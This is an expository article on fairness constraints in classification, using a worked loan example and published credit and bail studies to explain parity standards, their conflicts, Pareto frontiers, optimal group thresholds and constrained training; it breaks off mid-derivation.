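# Fairness constraints in classification and the Pareto-optimal decision rules they can miss

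## Decision rules, fairness measures and Pareto optimality

Researchers in machine learning, statistics and economics study whether classifiers, models that make or guide yes-or-no decisions about people, treat social groups fairly. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, and many American judges consult them when deciding which defendants to hold before trial. Classifiers often return a yes more readily for one group than for another, or make more mistakes about one group than about another, and researchers have proposed many numerical tests for such differences. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had already proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests, and had shown that the definitions could not all hold at the same time. The usual remedy today is to make a classifier pass one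 chosen test and otherwise perform as well as it can. Fewer researchers have studied which better decisions this remedy leaves out.

### Decision rules and a loan example

A decision rule is a function *d(x)* from what the decision-maker knows about a person, the features *x*, to a decision. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) let *d(x)* be any number from 0 to 1, representing the probability of a yes, so a rule can decide some cases at random. A deterministic rule uses only 0 and 1. The definition covers a neural network, a points table and a loan officer with fixed habits, because it depends only on who gets which decision.

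Whether a bank should approve a loan depends on whether the applicant will repay, which the bank does not know in advance. At best it knows the success probability *p(x)*, the chance that a person with features *x* has the good outcome. If *p(x)* is 0.6, six in ten applicants with those features will repay, but the bank cannot tell which ones. In practice a model has to estimate *p(x)* from past records. Most of the theory takes it as known, which separates the problems of fairness from the problems of prediction.

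Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. They fall into three bands.

| Band | Success probability | People in A | People in B | Average worth of one loan to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.9 | 50 | 20 | +0.8 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 20 | 30 | +0.2 |
| Bottom | 0.2 | 30 | 50 | −0.6 |

The lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1 from a default. A loan to someone with success probability *p* is therefore worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is positive when *p* is above one half. Total utility is a sum over applicants, so the lender can decide each case separately, approving the top two bands and refusing the bottom one. It makes 70 loans in A, worth 44, and 50 loans in B, worth 22. Total utility is 66, and no other rule earns more.

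Without a fairness constraint, the best decision rule is always a threshold, a cut-off on success probability whose level depends on the stakes. In a worked case in *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026), a wrong yes loses half as much as a right yes gains, and the cut-off drops from one half to one third. Corbett-Davies and colleagues derive the same form for bail, where a court that weighs preventing violent crime against the cost of detention should detain a defendant when the probability of a violent crime exceeds that cost, measured in crimes prevented.

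In the example, group membership is the protected attribute, the characteristic (such as sex, race or age) across which the decision-maker assesses fairness. The base rate is the share of a group that has the good outcome. Group A is expected to have 45 + 12 + 6 = 63 repayers and group B 18 + 18 + 10 = 46, so the base rates are 0.63 and 0.46. The table does not show why they differ, and income gaps, past discrimination or faulty records could each produce these rates.

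The lender approves 70% of A and 50% of B without using the group label, so deleting the protected attribute from the data would not change its decisions. In real data, deleting the attribute often changes little because other features predict it. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call this problem redundant encodings.

### Four measures and their parity standards

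These tests compare groups rather than individuals. Each test computes a single number for every group, and a decision rule passes if the numbers match. Most of the tests use one of four measures. The last two columns give the values of these measures under the lender's best rule.

| Measure | Meaning in the loan example | Parity standard | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of the whole group that gets a loan | Demographic parity | 0.70 | 0.50 |
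| True positive rate | Among those who would repay, the share that gets a loan | Equal opportunity | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| False positive rate | Among those who would default, the share that gets a loan | Equalized odds (together with equal true positive rates) | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Predictive value | Among those who get a loan, the share that repays | Predictive parity | 0.81 | 0.72 |

A single cut-off for everybody fails all four tests because the groups differ in make-up. B's repayers are in the bottom band more often than A's (10 of 46 against 6 of 63), so the cut-off rejects a larger share of them. B's successful applicants come mostly from the middle band, so a smaller share of them repay. According to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), a single threshold that ignores group membership usually cannot meet standards of this kind, and a lender that wants to meet one at the lowest cost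 will often need group-specific thresholds, a different cut-off for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single threshold does satisfy one fairness ideal, because it holds every individual to the same standard.

Each parity standard has a rationale, and each has a weak spot.

A lender can check demographic parity without knowing who repaid, which is useful because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reports that many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections. A lender could satisfy the standard by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the approval rates match. And where base rates differ, the standard rules out even perfect decisions.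 A lender with perfect foresight would approve the 63 repayers in A and the 46 in B, and fail the test by 17 points.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements. Perfectly accurate decisions satisfy both. Equal opportunity is weaker because it constrains only how the lender treats people who would repay. Both depend on reliable outcome data.

Predictive parity requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. When it fails, as it does in the example, the lender knows that an approved applicant from B is less likely to repay than one from A, and has a reason to treat the two differently. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) makes this argument for calibration, a related standard for scores. A score is calibrated within groups if, in every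 group, six in ten people given a score of 0.6 have the outcome, and likewise for other scores.

Few decision-makers will insist on exact equality, so it helps to measure how far a rule departs from it with a number called a fairness score. One such score is the absolute gap in selection rates, which is 0.20 under the lender's best rule and 0 under demographic parity. Wilms and Heitz also allow scores based on other ideas of justice, such as the average benefit to the worst-off group, where higher is better.

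### Why the standards conflict

When base rates differ, the standards cannot all hold together. This became clear in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending, so a "yes" means "high risk". In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had marked black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that its high-risk label satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that when base rates differ, an imperfect classifier with equal predictive value in both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so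 the program could not satisfy predictive parity and also have equal error rates in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem for risk scores. Calibration within groups, equal average scores among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores among people who do not can all hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A score can almost meet all three conditions only if the data almost fit one of those two cases. Their model takes the true probabilities as known, so more accurate estimates would not remove the conflict.

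Chouldechova's proof rests on an identity that holds for any classifier in any group. With *b* for the base rate and *v* for the predictive value,

false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × true positive rate.

If two groups have the same predictive value and true positive rate, their false positive rates can differ only through the first factor. In the loan example that factor is 63/37, or about 1.70, for A and 46/54, or about 0.85, for B. A lender that equalised predictive value and true positive rates would therefore have to lend to would-be defaulters in A at about twice the rate it does in B. Equal opportunity and predictive parity can hold together, but they conflict here with equal false positive rates.

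Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict. Bargh and colleagues show that the two hold together only if base rates are equal or the classifier is random. In one version of their hypothetical mortgage example, 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers repay their mortgages, as do 200 of 2,000 young workers. The bank preselects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group, which meets both standards exactly but is no better than choosing at random. Matsui Smola and Smola give the general statement for scores. If base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can have at most one of three properties: the same distribution in both groups, the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning in both groups. A standard therefore has to be chosen before any optimisation, and the mathematics does not determine which one.

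### Pareto dominance and the two frontiers

Even with the standard settled, the decision-maker has at least two goals and usually no agreed rate for trading one against the other. Economists handle such cases with Pareto dominance. One rule Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines a decision policy as Pareto efficient if it is feasible and no feasible alternative dominates it, and the Pareto frontier as the set of all efficient policies. A dominated rule is hard to defend, because switching to the rule that dominates it would improve at least one goal and worsen none. Whether a rule is dominated depends on which goals count, and the literature on fair classification uses two different lists.

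The first list contains the decision-maker's utility and the fairness score. The undominated rules make up the performance-fairness frontier, which Wilms and Heitz study across all possible decision rules. Papers that measure performance by accuracy often call it a fairness-accuracy frontier. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) describe it as the set of models that cannot improve on either measure without getting worse on the other. The frontier matters legally because a court in a discrimination case may ask whether the decision-maker could have reached its goal with less inequality, and a rule off the frontier makes it easier to answer yes.

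The second list contains the welfare of group A and the welfare of group B, but not the decision-maker's profit. In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) define this list's frontier, the group-welfare frontier, as the set of policies under which neither group can gain unless the other loses. They find it by maximising a weighted average of the two groups' welfare for every possible weighting.

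Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who get a yes, assuming that a yes is good for whoever receives it. Using that measure for now, we can compare four rules the lender might adopt.

| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Lender's utility | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two bands in both groups | 70 | 50 | 66 | 0.20 |
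| Top band in A, top two bands in B | 50 | 50 | 62 | 0 |
| Top band in both groups | 50 | 20 | 56 | 0.30 |
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 18 | 0 |

Lending only to the top band is a poor rule on either list, because lending to the top two bands in both groups earns more, has a smaller gap and gives each group more loans.

The parity rule makes 50 loans in each group, and no rule dominates it on performance and fairness. Only rules with equal selection rates match its gap of zero, and none of them earns more than its 62. One more loan in each group would gain 0.2 from A and lose 0.6 on B, and one fewer in each would give up 0.8 from A and 0.2 from B. On group welfare, the lender's original rule dominates the parity rule because it gives A 20 more loans and B the same number. The parity rule closes the gap only by taking loans away from A, which is known as levelling down.

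Lending to everyone is the reverse case. It is undominated on group welfare because no rule can give either group more loans. But the parity rule dominates it on performance and fairness, because both rules have a gap of zero and the parity rule has a utility of 62 rather than 18.

The frontier also depends on how welfare is measured. If a default hurts the borrower as much as a repaid loan helps, each loan is worth 2*p* − 1 to the borrower as well as to the lender. Lending to everyone then gives group A a total of 26 and group B a total of −8. The lender's original rule gives them 44 and 22, the best possible for both groups, so it still dominates the parity rule, which gives them 40 and 22. With no cap on lending, the group-welfare frontier in this example is a single point under either measure. But if the lender had only 120 loans to give and welfare were again the share approved, any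 division that used all 120 would be on the frontier, since one more loan for A would mean one fewer for B.

Some authors treat both group outcomes and fairness as goals. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) use the expected error for each group and the difference between the two errors. They say one outcome dominates another if both errors and the difference are smaller. They too call the undominated outcomes a fairness-accuracy frontier, so the name alone does not show which goals an author means. Because the difference counts as a goal, a rule that is worse for both groups than another can stay on the frontier if its group errors are closer together, which would be impossible if only group welfare counted.

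### Constraining and mapping

A decision-maker can choose a rule by two broad procedures. In constrained maximisation, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues apply to bail, the decision-maker fixes a fairness standard and a slack (the largest gap it will permit), then picks the rule with the highest utility among those that comply (the constraint set). In the frontier procedure, the decision-maker first identifies the undominated rules and then chooses among them, as Viviano and Bradic do when they select the fairest rule on the group-welfare frontier.

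## The best decision rule under a parity constraint

Constrained maximisation is easiest to follow when the decision-maker knows everyone's success probability and has to meet the parity standard exactly. The best rule is then to set a separate cut-off on success probability for each group and accept the people above it. The loan example shows that such a rule can make one group much worse off without benefiting the other.

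### Demographic parity

Write *p* for an applicant's success probability and *d* for the chance of a yes. The lender wants to maximise

*U* = sum over all applicants of *d* × (2*p* − 1).

Demographic parity ties the lender's cases together, because one more loan in A now has to go with more lending in B. Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for maximising under a condition, untie them by replacing the condition with a price. Choose a number λ and subtract λ times the gap in selection rates from utility:

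*L* = *U* − λ × (selection rate in A − selection rate in B).

If A has *m* members and B has *n*, each loan in A adds 1/*m* to A's selection rate and each loan in B adds 1/*n* to B's. Each applicant in A therefore contributes *d* × (2*p* − 1 − λ/*m*) to *L*, and each applicant in B contributes *d* × (2*p* − 1 + λ/*n*). The λ terms lower the value of every loan in A by λ/*m* and raise the value of every loan in B by λ/*n*.

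Nothing links the applicants any longer, so the lender maximises *L* by approving everyone whose bracket is positive. That gives

- in A, approve if *p* > 1/2 + λ/(2*m*);
- in B, approve if *p* > 1/2 − λ/(2*n*).

The last step is to raise or lower λ until the two selection rates match. The resulting threshold rule is the best rule that satisfies parity. Under any rule with equal selection rates, the λ term is zero, so *L* equals *U*. The threshold rule has the highest *L* of all rules, so no rule with equal selection rates can have a higher *U*.

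In the loan example, both groups have 100 members, so λ = 40 means a charge of 0.4 per loan in A and a subsidy of 0.4 per loan in B. The cut-offs become 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. The lender approves A's top band and B's top two bands, which is 50 people in each group, so parity holds and the rule is optimal under the constraint. Any λ between 20 and 60 gives the same decisions. This is the parity rule from the earlier comparison, which refuses A's middle band and earns 62 instead of 66.

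B's cut-off has dropped from 0.5 to 0.3, but nobody in B has a success probability in that range, so B gets the same 50 loans as before. The lender closes the gap in the cheapest way, which here is to lend less to A. If B had some applicants at 0.45, approving each one would cost the lender 0.1, less than refusing someone in A's middle band, so the best parity rule would approve them. Whether the disadvantaged group gains from the constraint therefore depends on how many of its members lie just below the old cut-off.

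### Equal opportunity

For equal opportunity the gap in *L* is the gap in true positive rates. Suppose A has *r* expected repayers and B has *s*. A loan to someone in A with success probability *p* adds *p*/*r* to A's true positive rate, so the price now falls on expected repayers rather than on loans. The applicant in A contributes *d* × (2*p* − 1 − λ*p*/*r*), which is positive when

*p* > 1 / (2 − λ/*r*),

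and the cut-off in B is 1 / (2 + λ/*s*). Under demographic parity the cut-offs moved by a fixed amount. Here the lender rescales them.

With 63 expected repayers in A and 46 in B, λ = 21 puts the cut-offs at 0.6 for A and about 0.41 for B. B's approvals again do not change, so B gains nothing and its true positive rate stays at 36 out of 46, or 0.78. A's rate has to fall to match, so the lender lends to 49.3 of A's 63 expected repayers. The top band supplies 45 of them, and the other 4.3 come from about seven loans in the middle band. Everyone in the middle band is exactly at the cut-off, so the lender loses nothing by choosing the seven by lot. It refuses the other 13 or so, and utility is about 63.4.

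### The threshold theorem

People proposed using separate cut-offs for each group to meet a parity standard before anyone proved that no other rule does better. In 2016 Hardt and colleagues proved, as a preliminary result, that if a standard depends only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group, some best rule uses only a person's success probability and group. Given any rule that meets the standard, one can instead decide each person's case as if that person had the features of someone drawn at random from the same group with the same success probability. The joint statistics stay the same, so the new rule is as accurate and as fair as the original.

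In 2017 Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved the threshold theorem for bail decisions, where the positive decision is detention, under three constraints: equal detention rates, equal detention rates among defendants with similar records, and equal false positive rates. The first constraint, demographic parity, is straightforward because a court that must detain the same share of each group does best by detaining the riskiest defendants in each.

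The proof for equal false positive rates is harder and uses an exchange argument. Suppose a rule satisfies the constraint but, within one group, detains ten defendants who each have a 0.2 chance of committing a violent crime and releases twenty who each have a 0.6 chance. Releasing the ten and detaining the twenty would free eight people who would have committed no violent crime and detain eight others who would have committed none, so the false positive rate would not change. The number of crimes prevented would rise from 2 to 12. The court would detain ten more people, but by assumption each detention does less harm than one crime, so the exchange is worth making. Any rule that is not a threshold rule allows an exchange of this kind.

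The theorem assumes that success probabilities (here, risks) are spread smoothly over the whole range from 0 to 1, with no clumps of people at a single value. A cut-off can then achieve any selection rate exactly, and the best rule is unique. The loan example doesn't meet this assumption, so the lender had to draw lots in A's middle band.

### Equalized odds and the need for lotteries

Equalized odds imposes two conditions at once, and separate cut-offs for each group are usually not enough to meet them. Hardt and colleagues explain why with ROC curves. A group's ROC curve shows the false positive rate (horizontal axis) and the true positive rate (vertical axis) at every possible cut-off. It runs from (0, 0), where the lender approves nobody, to (1, 1), where it approves everyone. A more informative score gives a higher curve.

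Equal opportunity only requires the two groups to have the same true positive rate, so each can stay on its own curve. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate, which puts both groups at the same point. Their curves may meet only at the ends, or at a point that suits nobody. But a lender can reach any point between a curve and the diagonal, which represents pure chance, by randomly assigning each applicant one of two cut-offs. It then approves everyone above the higher cut-off, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability. Every group can reach the points that lie under all the curves, and the best of these are on the upper edge of that region. At each false positive rate, this edge follows the lowest curve.

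In the loan example, the lender's original rule gives B a false positive rate of 0.26 and a true positive rate of 0.78. At the same false positive rate in A, the lender could reach a true positive rate of 0.82, so to match B's rates it must decide A's cases less accurately than it could. One way is to approve everyone in A's top band, plus about six people from the middle band and two or three from the bottom band. Utility drops to about 61.7, below the figure for demographic parity, and B's loans again do not change.

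| Standard imposed | Loans in A | Loans in B | Lender's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50 | 66 |
| Equal opportunity | about 57 | 50 | about 63.4 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 62 |
| Equalized odds | about 59 | 50 | about 61.7 |

### What parity costs in real data

Hardt and colleagues tested the standards on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for Asian, white, Hispanic and black borrowers. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed that the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, so lending to someone who defaults costs it about four and a half times as much as turning down someone who would have paid.

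| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One score cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The single score cut-off earned slightly less than the most profitable rule, which adjusts for small differences between groups in the default risk that a given credit score implies. Under both rules, black borrowers who would not default had a much harder time getting a loan than other borrowers who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this pattern. Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity, because it forces the lender to classify every group as poorly as the group for which the score works worst.

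The percentages are illustrative. Hardt and colleagues measured default on any account, which is much more common than default on a particular new loan, because the more common outcome shows the differences between standards more clearly. For a new loan, the same cut-off would mean a risk of about 2%. The most expensive standard also varies, from demographic parity in the credit data to equalized odds in the loan example.

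Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured how fairness constraints affect violent crime, using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, the Florida county at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. Their own risk model, trained without race as an input, predicted slightly better than COMPAS, and adding race did not improve it. Holding the share of defendants detained at 30%, they then compared the best rule under each fairness standard with the best unconstrained rule.

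| Standard | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom the unconstrained rule would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

Because the number of detainees is fixed, detaining a low-risk defendant means releasing a riskier one. Ignoring parity has drawbacks too. The best single cut-off detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of the black defendants and 14% of the white ones.

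These estimates count a crime only if it led to an arrest. Heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods can make black defendants look riskier than white defendants who behave the same way, which would overstate the loss from requiring parity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think the problem is smaller for violent crime, where the racial make-up of arrests roughly matches what victims report. They also warn that their measure of utility leaves out long-term effects.

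*The cost of fairness in binary classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2018) examines why the constraint causes a larger loss in some cases than in others. An earlier version, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), contains the derivations. When the rule is deterministic, the loss comes from the people whose decisions the constraint changes, and each of them adds an amount proportional to the distance between their success probability and the unconstrained cut-off. In the loan example, demographic parity changed 20 decisions and the lender lost 0.2 on each, or 4 in total. If the success probability in A's middle band had been 0.8 instead of 0.6, the lender would have lost 0.6 on each refusal in that band.

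The total loss of accuracy therefore depends on how similarly the features predict the outcome and group membership. Menon and Williamson give a simple case in which people are spread evenly along a line, everyone to the right of zero succeeds, and everyone to the right of a point *t* belongs to the protected group. If *t* is zero, success and membership coincide, and any move towards parity reduces accuracy. As *t* moves to the right, they overlap less, and the lender can move further towards parity without losing accuracy. Parity also requires little loss of accuracy when the features reveal little about group membership.

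Their other result concerns lenders that must meet the constraint but do not observe the group, or may not use it. The best rule then sets a cut-off for each applicant rather than for each group. The cut-off rises with the probability, judged from the other features, that the applicant belongs to the group whose approvals have to fall. Even without the group label, two people with the same success probability can therefore get different decisions because one of them looks more like a member of A.

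### Later results and the exact guarantee

The founding theorems left the cut-offs implicit or covered only special cases. In 2019 Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues gave a formula for the cut-offs under equal opportunity. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) showed that group cut-offs remain optimal in a broader setting if the rule may randomise among people exactly at a cut-off. In *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) dropped the smoothness assumption and wrote out the cut-offs for demographic parity. Their formula matches the one derived above, with each group's shift inversely proportional to its size. If A has four times as many members as B, B's cut-off moves four times as far as A's, because each decision changes the selection rate more in a smaller group.

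The same three researchers replaced that paper with a more general one, *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024). It uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics that shows how to detect as many true effects as possible while capping false alarms. Fair classification is the same kind of problem whenever the fairness gap is a weighted sum of people's chances of a positive decision. The 2024 paper covers equalized odds, demographic parity with more than two groups, and decisions made without the group label.

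*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to decisions with more than two options, such as sorting applicants into several loan products. The best rule adds a fairness correction to the probability of each option and picks the option with the highest total. The theorem holds for any slack above zero and needs no smoothness assumption. It requires only that some classifier meets the standard exactly, and a classifier that gives everyone the same answer always does. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) restates the cut-offs for demographic parity and equal opportunity in the form derived here and uses them to estimate the best accuracy that any classifier could reach.

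These theorems guarantee the highest utility among rules that satisfy the constraint, but only under certain conditions. The success probabilities must be correct given the features. The decision-maker's utility must be a sum over individual decisions, which rules out cases such as a university that wants a diverse class as well as strong students. The fairness measure must also be a weighted sum over people. Predictive parity is not, because its denominator includes the number of approvals, and its best rule can involve upper-bound thresholds. The best rule may also have to choose randomly among people with the same success probability. The proofs don't address how many loans either group receives or whether the loans benefit the borrowers.

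The score need not match the true success probabilities exactly. Hardt and colleagues showed that if it is close to them, adjusting it to meet equalized odds or equal opportunity gives a rule close to the best one, with a loss at most proportional to the error in the score. This guarantee is weak when the score is poor. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) cites theoretical work from 2017 showing that adjusting a trained model afterwards can miss the best achievable accuracy under equalized odds.

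Wilms and Heitz criticise the classical theorems for covering only standard error and selection rates, only equality as an ideal of justice, and only full parity. The last criticism is too strong, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that their proof also works when the court tolerates a limited gap in false positive rates, and Menon and Williamson wrote mainly about partial parity.

### The infra-marginality objection

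All these results assume that a gap in selection or error rates is worth closing. Corbett-Davies and colleagues doubt this, because a single cut-off can produce such gaps, as it does in the loan example. The gaps can arise even when base rates are equal. Suppose two groups of 100 people both have a base rate of 0.6. In group C, half the members have a success probability of 0.9 and half 0.3, while everyone in group D has 0.6. A lender with a cut-off of one half approves 50 people in C and all 100 in D. The true positive rate is 0.75 in C and 1 in D, the false positive rate is 0.125 in C and 1 in D, and the predictive value is 0.9 in C and 0.6 in D. The lender applied the same cut-off to everyone, so the gaps come entirely from how success probabilities are spread within each group.

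Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Marginal applicants, those right at the cut-off, show what standard a lender applies. Averages such as the error rate also include infra-marginal applicants, who are far from the cut-off and would get the same decision under many different standards. The problem first arose in research on human decisions. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) traces the "outcome test" to the economist Gary Becker, who proposed looking for discrimination by comparing how often decisions turn out well in each group. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this test can mislead in practice. They replaced it with a method that estimates the officers' cut-offs and the distribution of risk together.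 Anyone with access to an algorithm can read off its cut-offs without estimating them, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues find it odd that fairness measures still rely on averages.

They also note that, with race-specific cut-offs, a court may release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. American courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard of review, to such a rule.

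*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) found that tightening a group-fairness constraint raised its measure of infra-marginality on every synthetic dataset. This adds little to the finding that constraints reduce accuracy, because the measure stayed close to the classifier's error rate in those simulations.

One reply from defenders of error-rate standards is that the decision-maker is partly responsible for the spread of success probabilities. The lender cannot tell B's ten repayers in the bottom band from forty defaulters only because it has not collected the information that would distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues found that credit scores predicted default less well for minority borrowers than for white ones, and they argue that equal opportunity moves the burden of this uncertainty from the borrowers to the lender, who can do something about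 it. The loan example supports their argument about incentives. Suppose the lender could pay to identify five of those ten repayers. Without a constraint, the information is worth 5 to the lender. Under equal opportunity it is worth about 7.3, because a higher true positive rate in B also lets the lender approve more of A's middle band. The example gives less support to the claim that the lender carries the burden, because the 13 refused applicants in A carry part of it until the lender invests.

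Another reply is that people respond to the rule. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) observes that predictive parity matters most to the decision-maker, while equal error rates may matter more to applicants, especially when they can influence their own outcomes. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) likewise treats equal error rates as fairness to individuals who choose how to behave, because the rates determine how reliably good behaviour leads to a good decision. Under the lender's original rule, being a repayer rather than a defaulter raises the chance of a loan by 55 percentage points in A and 52 in B. Equalized odds would equalize this incentive, but by lowering A's to 52 points.

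A single cut-off is also weaker evidence of fair treatment than the objection implies. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a counterexample themselves. Suppose 20% of black and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. A biased official uses arrest records to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only black defendants. Redlining, in which lenders refused whole neighbourhoods and ignored the creditworthy people in them, worked similarly.

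Statistics alone may be unable to settle which side is right in a given case. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations to show this. In one, the most accurate score relies partly on a feature that merely stands in for group membership, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it relies only on income, which affects repayment directly and happens to differ between groups. Most people would object to the first score, and far fewer would object to the second. Yet scores, outcomes and group membership have the same joint distribution in both cases, so the error-rate gaps are identical. To tell the cases apart, we need to know what the features mean and how they came to be linked to the outcome.

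## Training a classifier under fairness constraints

The threshold theorem assumes that everyone's success probability is known. A real lender instead has records of past applicants' features, their group and whether they repaid. It must find the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes while keeping the fairness gap within the slack, choosing from a family such as linear scores, decision trees or neural networks. In-processing methods build the constraint into the training. Post-processing, which Hardt and colleagues introduced for equalized odds, trains a model with no constraint and then gives each group its own cut-offs.

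### Why rates are hard to train on

Most training algorithms rely on slopes. They calculate how the errors would change if each model parameter moved slightly, move the parameters in the direction that reduces them, and repeat. A selection rate has no useful slope because it is a step function. In the loan example, raising group A's cut-off from 0.3 to 0.59 leaves its selection rate at 70%. Once the cut-off passes 0.6, the whole middle band drops out and the rate falls to 50%. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. More applicants would make the steps smaller, but the slope between them would still be zero.

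The constraint set is also not convex, so a rule halfway between two permitted rules may break the constraint. Cut-offs of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B give each group 50 loans. Cut-offs of 1 for both groups give nobody a loan, which also satisfies demographic parity. The cut-offs halfway between these, 0.85 for A and 0.65 for B, give A 50 loans and B only 20. An algorithm that improves a rule in small steps can therefore stop at one that is better than nearby permitted rules but much worse than the best one.

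Accuracy is also a step function, so classifiers are usually trained on a smooth loss that penalises a mistake more heavily the more confident the model was. Early work on fair training likewise replaced the fairness constraint with a smooth substitute.

### Smooth stand-ins for the rate gap

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, worked mainly with linear classifiers, which say yes when a weighted sum of the features is positive. The size and sign of that sum, *d(x)*, show how far an applicant is from the decision boundary and on which side. Instead of the gap in selection rates, Zafar and colleagues constrain the covariance between this distance and group membership:

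−*c* ≤ (1/*N*) × sum over applicants of (*z* − average *z*) × *d(x)* ≤ *c*.

Here *z* is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, *N* is the number of applicants and *c* is the slack. The covariance is linear in the weights, so the constraint set is convex and standard software can find the best classifier in it. The group label is needed only during training.

With two groups, the covariance is proportional to the difference between their average scores, where a score is a person's signed distance from the boundary. A covariance of zero means equal average scores, but groups with equal averages can have very different selection rates. Suppose 90 of the 100 people in one group score +0.1, just above the boundary, and the other ten score −0.9. In the second group, ten people score +0.9 and 90 score −0.1. Both averages are zero, yet the selection rates are 90% and 10%. Zafar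 and colleagues write that equal selection rates imply a covariance close to zero in a large sample, but this is not true in general, because half of each group can be above the boundary while one group's average score is much higher. They acknowledge that they have only observed the link between covariance and selection rates, not derived it.

The link held in their data. They used census records of 45,222 American adults to predict who earned more than $50,000, and records of 41,188 bank customers to predict who would take out a term deposit. As they tightened *c*, the ratio between the two groups' selection rates rose towards 1. In the census data, the classifiers selected fewer men and more women. In the bank data, where the groups were customers aged 25 to 60 and everyone else, the only change was that the classifiers selected fewer of the younger and older customers, because that reduced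 accuracy less. This is levelling down, as in the loan example. Zafar and colleagues disliked the result for business reasons and proposed a second version, which minimises the covariance while limiting how much worse the model may fit each person. A bank can use it to keep selecting everyone the unconstrained classifier selected. The classifier then selected more people in both groups, and was less accurate for the same ratio of selection rates.

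Zafar and colleagues also point out that their trade-off is Pareto optimal because the problem is convex. But the frontier is between the smooth loss and the covariance, so a classifier on it may still be dominated on accuracy and the gap in selection rates.

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, started from standard learning theory. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the classifier with the lowest average loss on the data, on the assumption that this average is close to the true one. They added the condition that, among people with the good outcome, the average loss may differ by at most ε between groups. If the loss simply counts mistakes, this is equal opportunity with slack ε. Their theorem uses a quantity *B(n)*, which bounds how far the average loss on *n* examples can be from the true average for any classifier in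 the family. For many families it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Suppose the data contain *r* repayers from A and *s* from B, and the slack in training is ε + *B(r)* + *B(s)*. Then, with high probability,

- the classifier's true loss is at most 2*B(n)* above that of the best classifier with slack ε;
- its true gap is at most ε + 2*B(r)* + 2*B(s)*.

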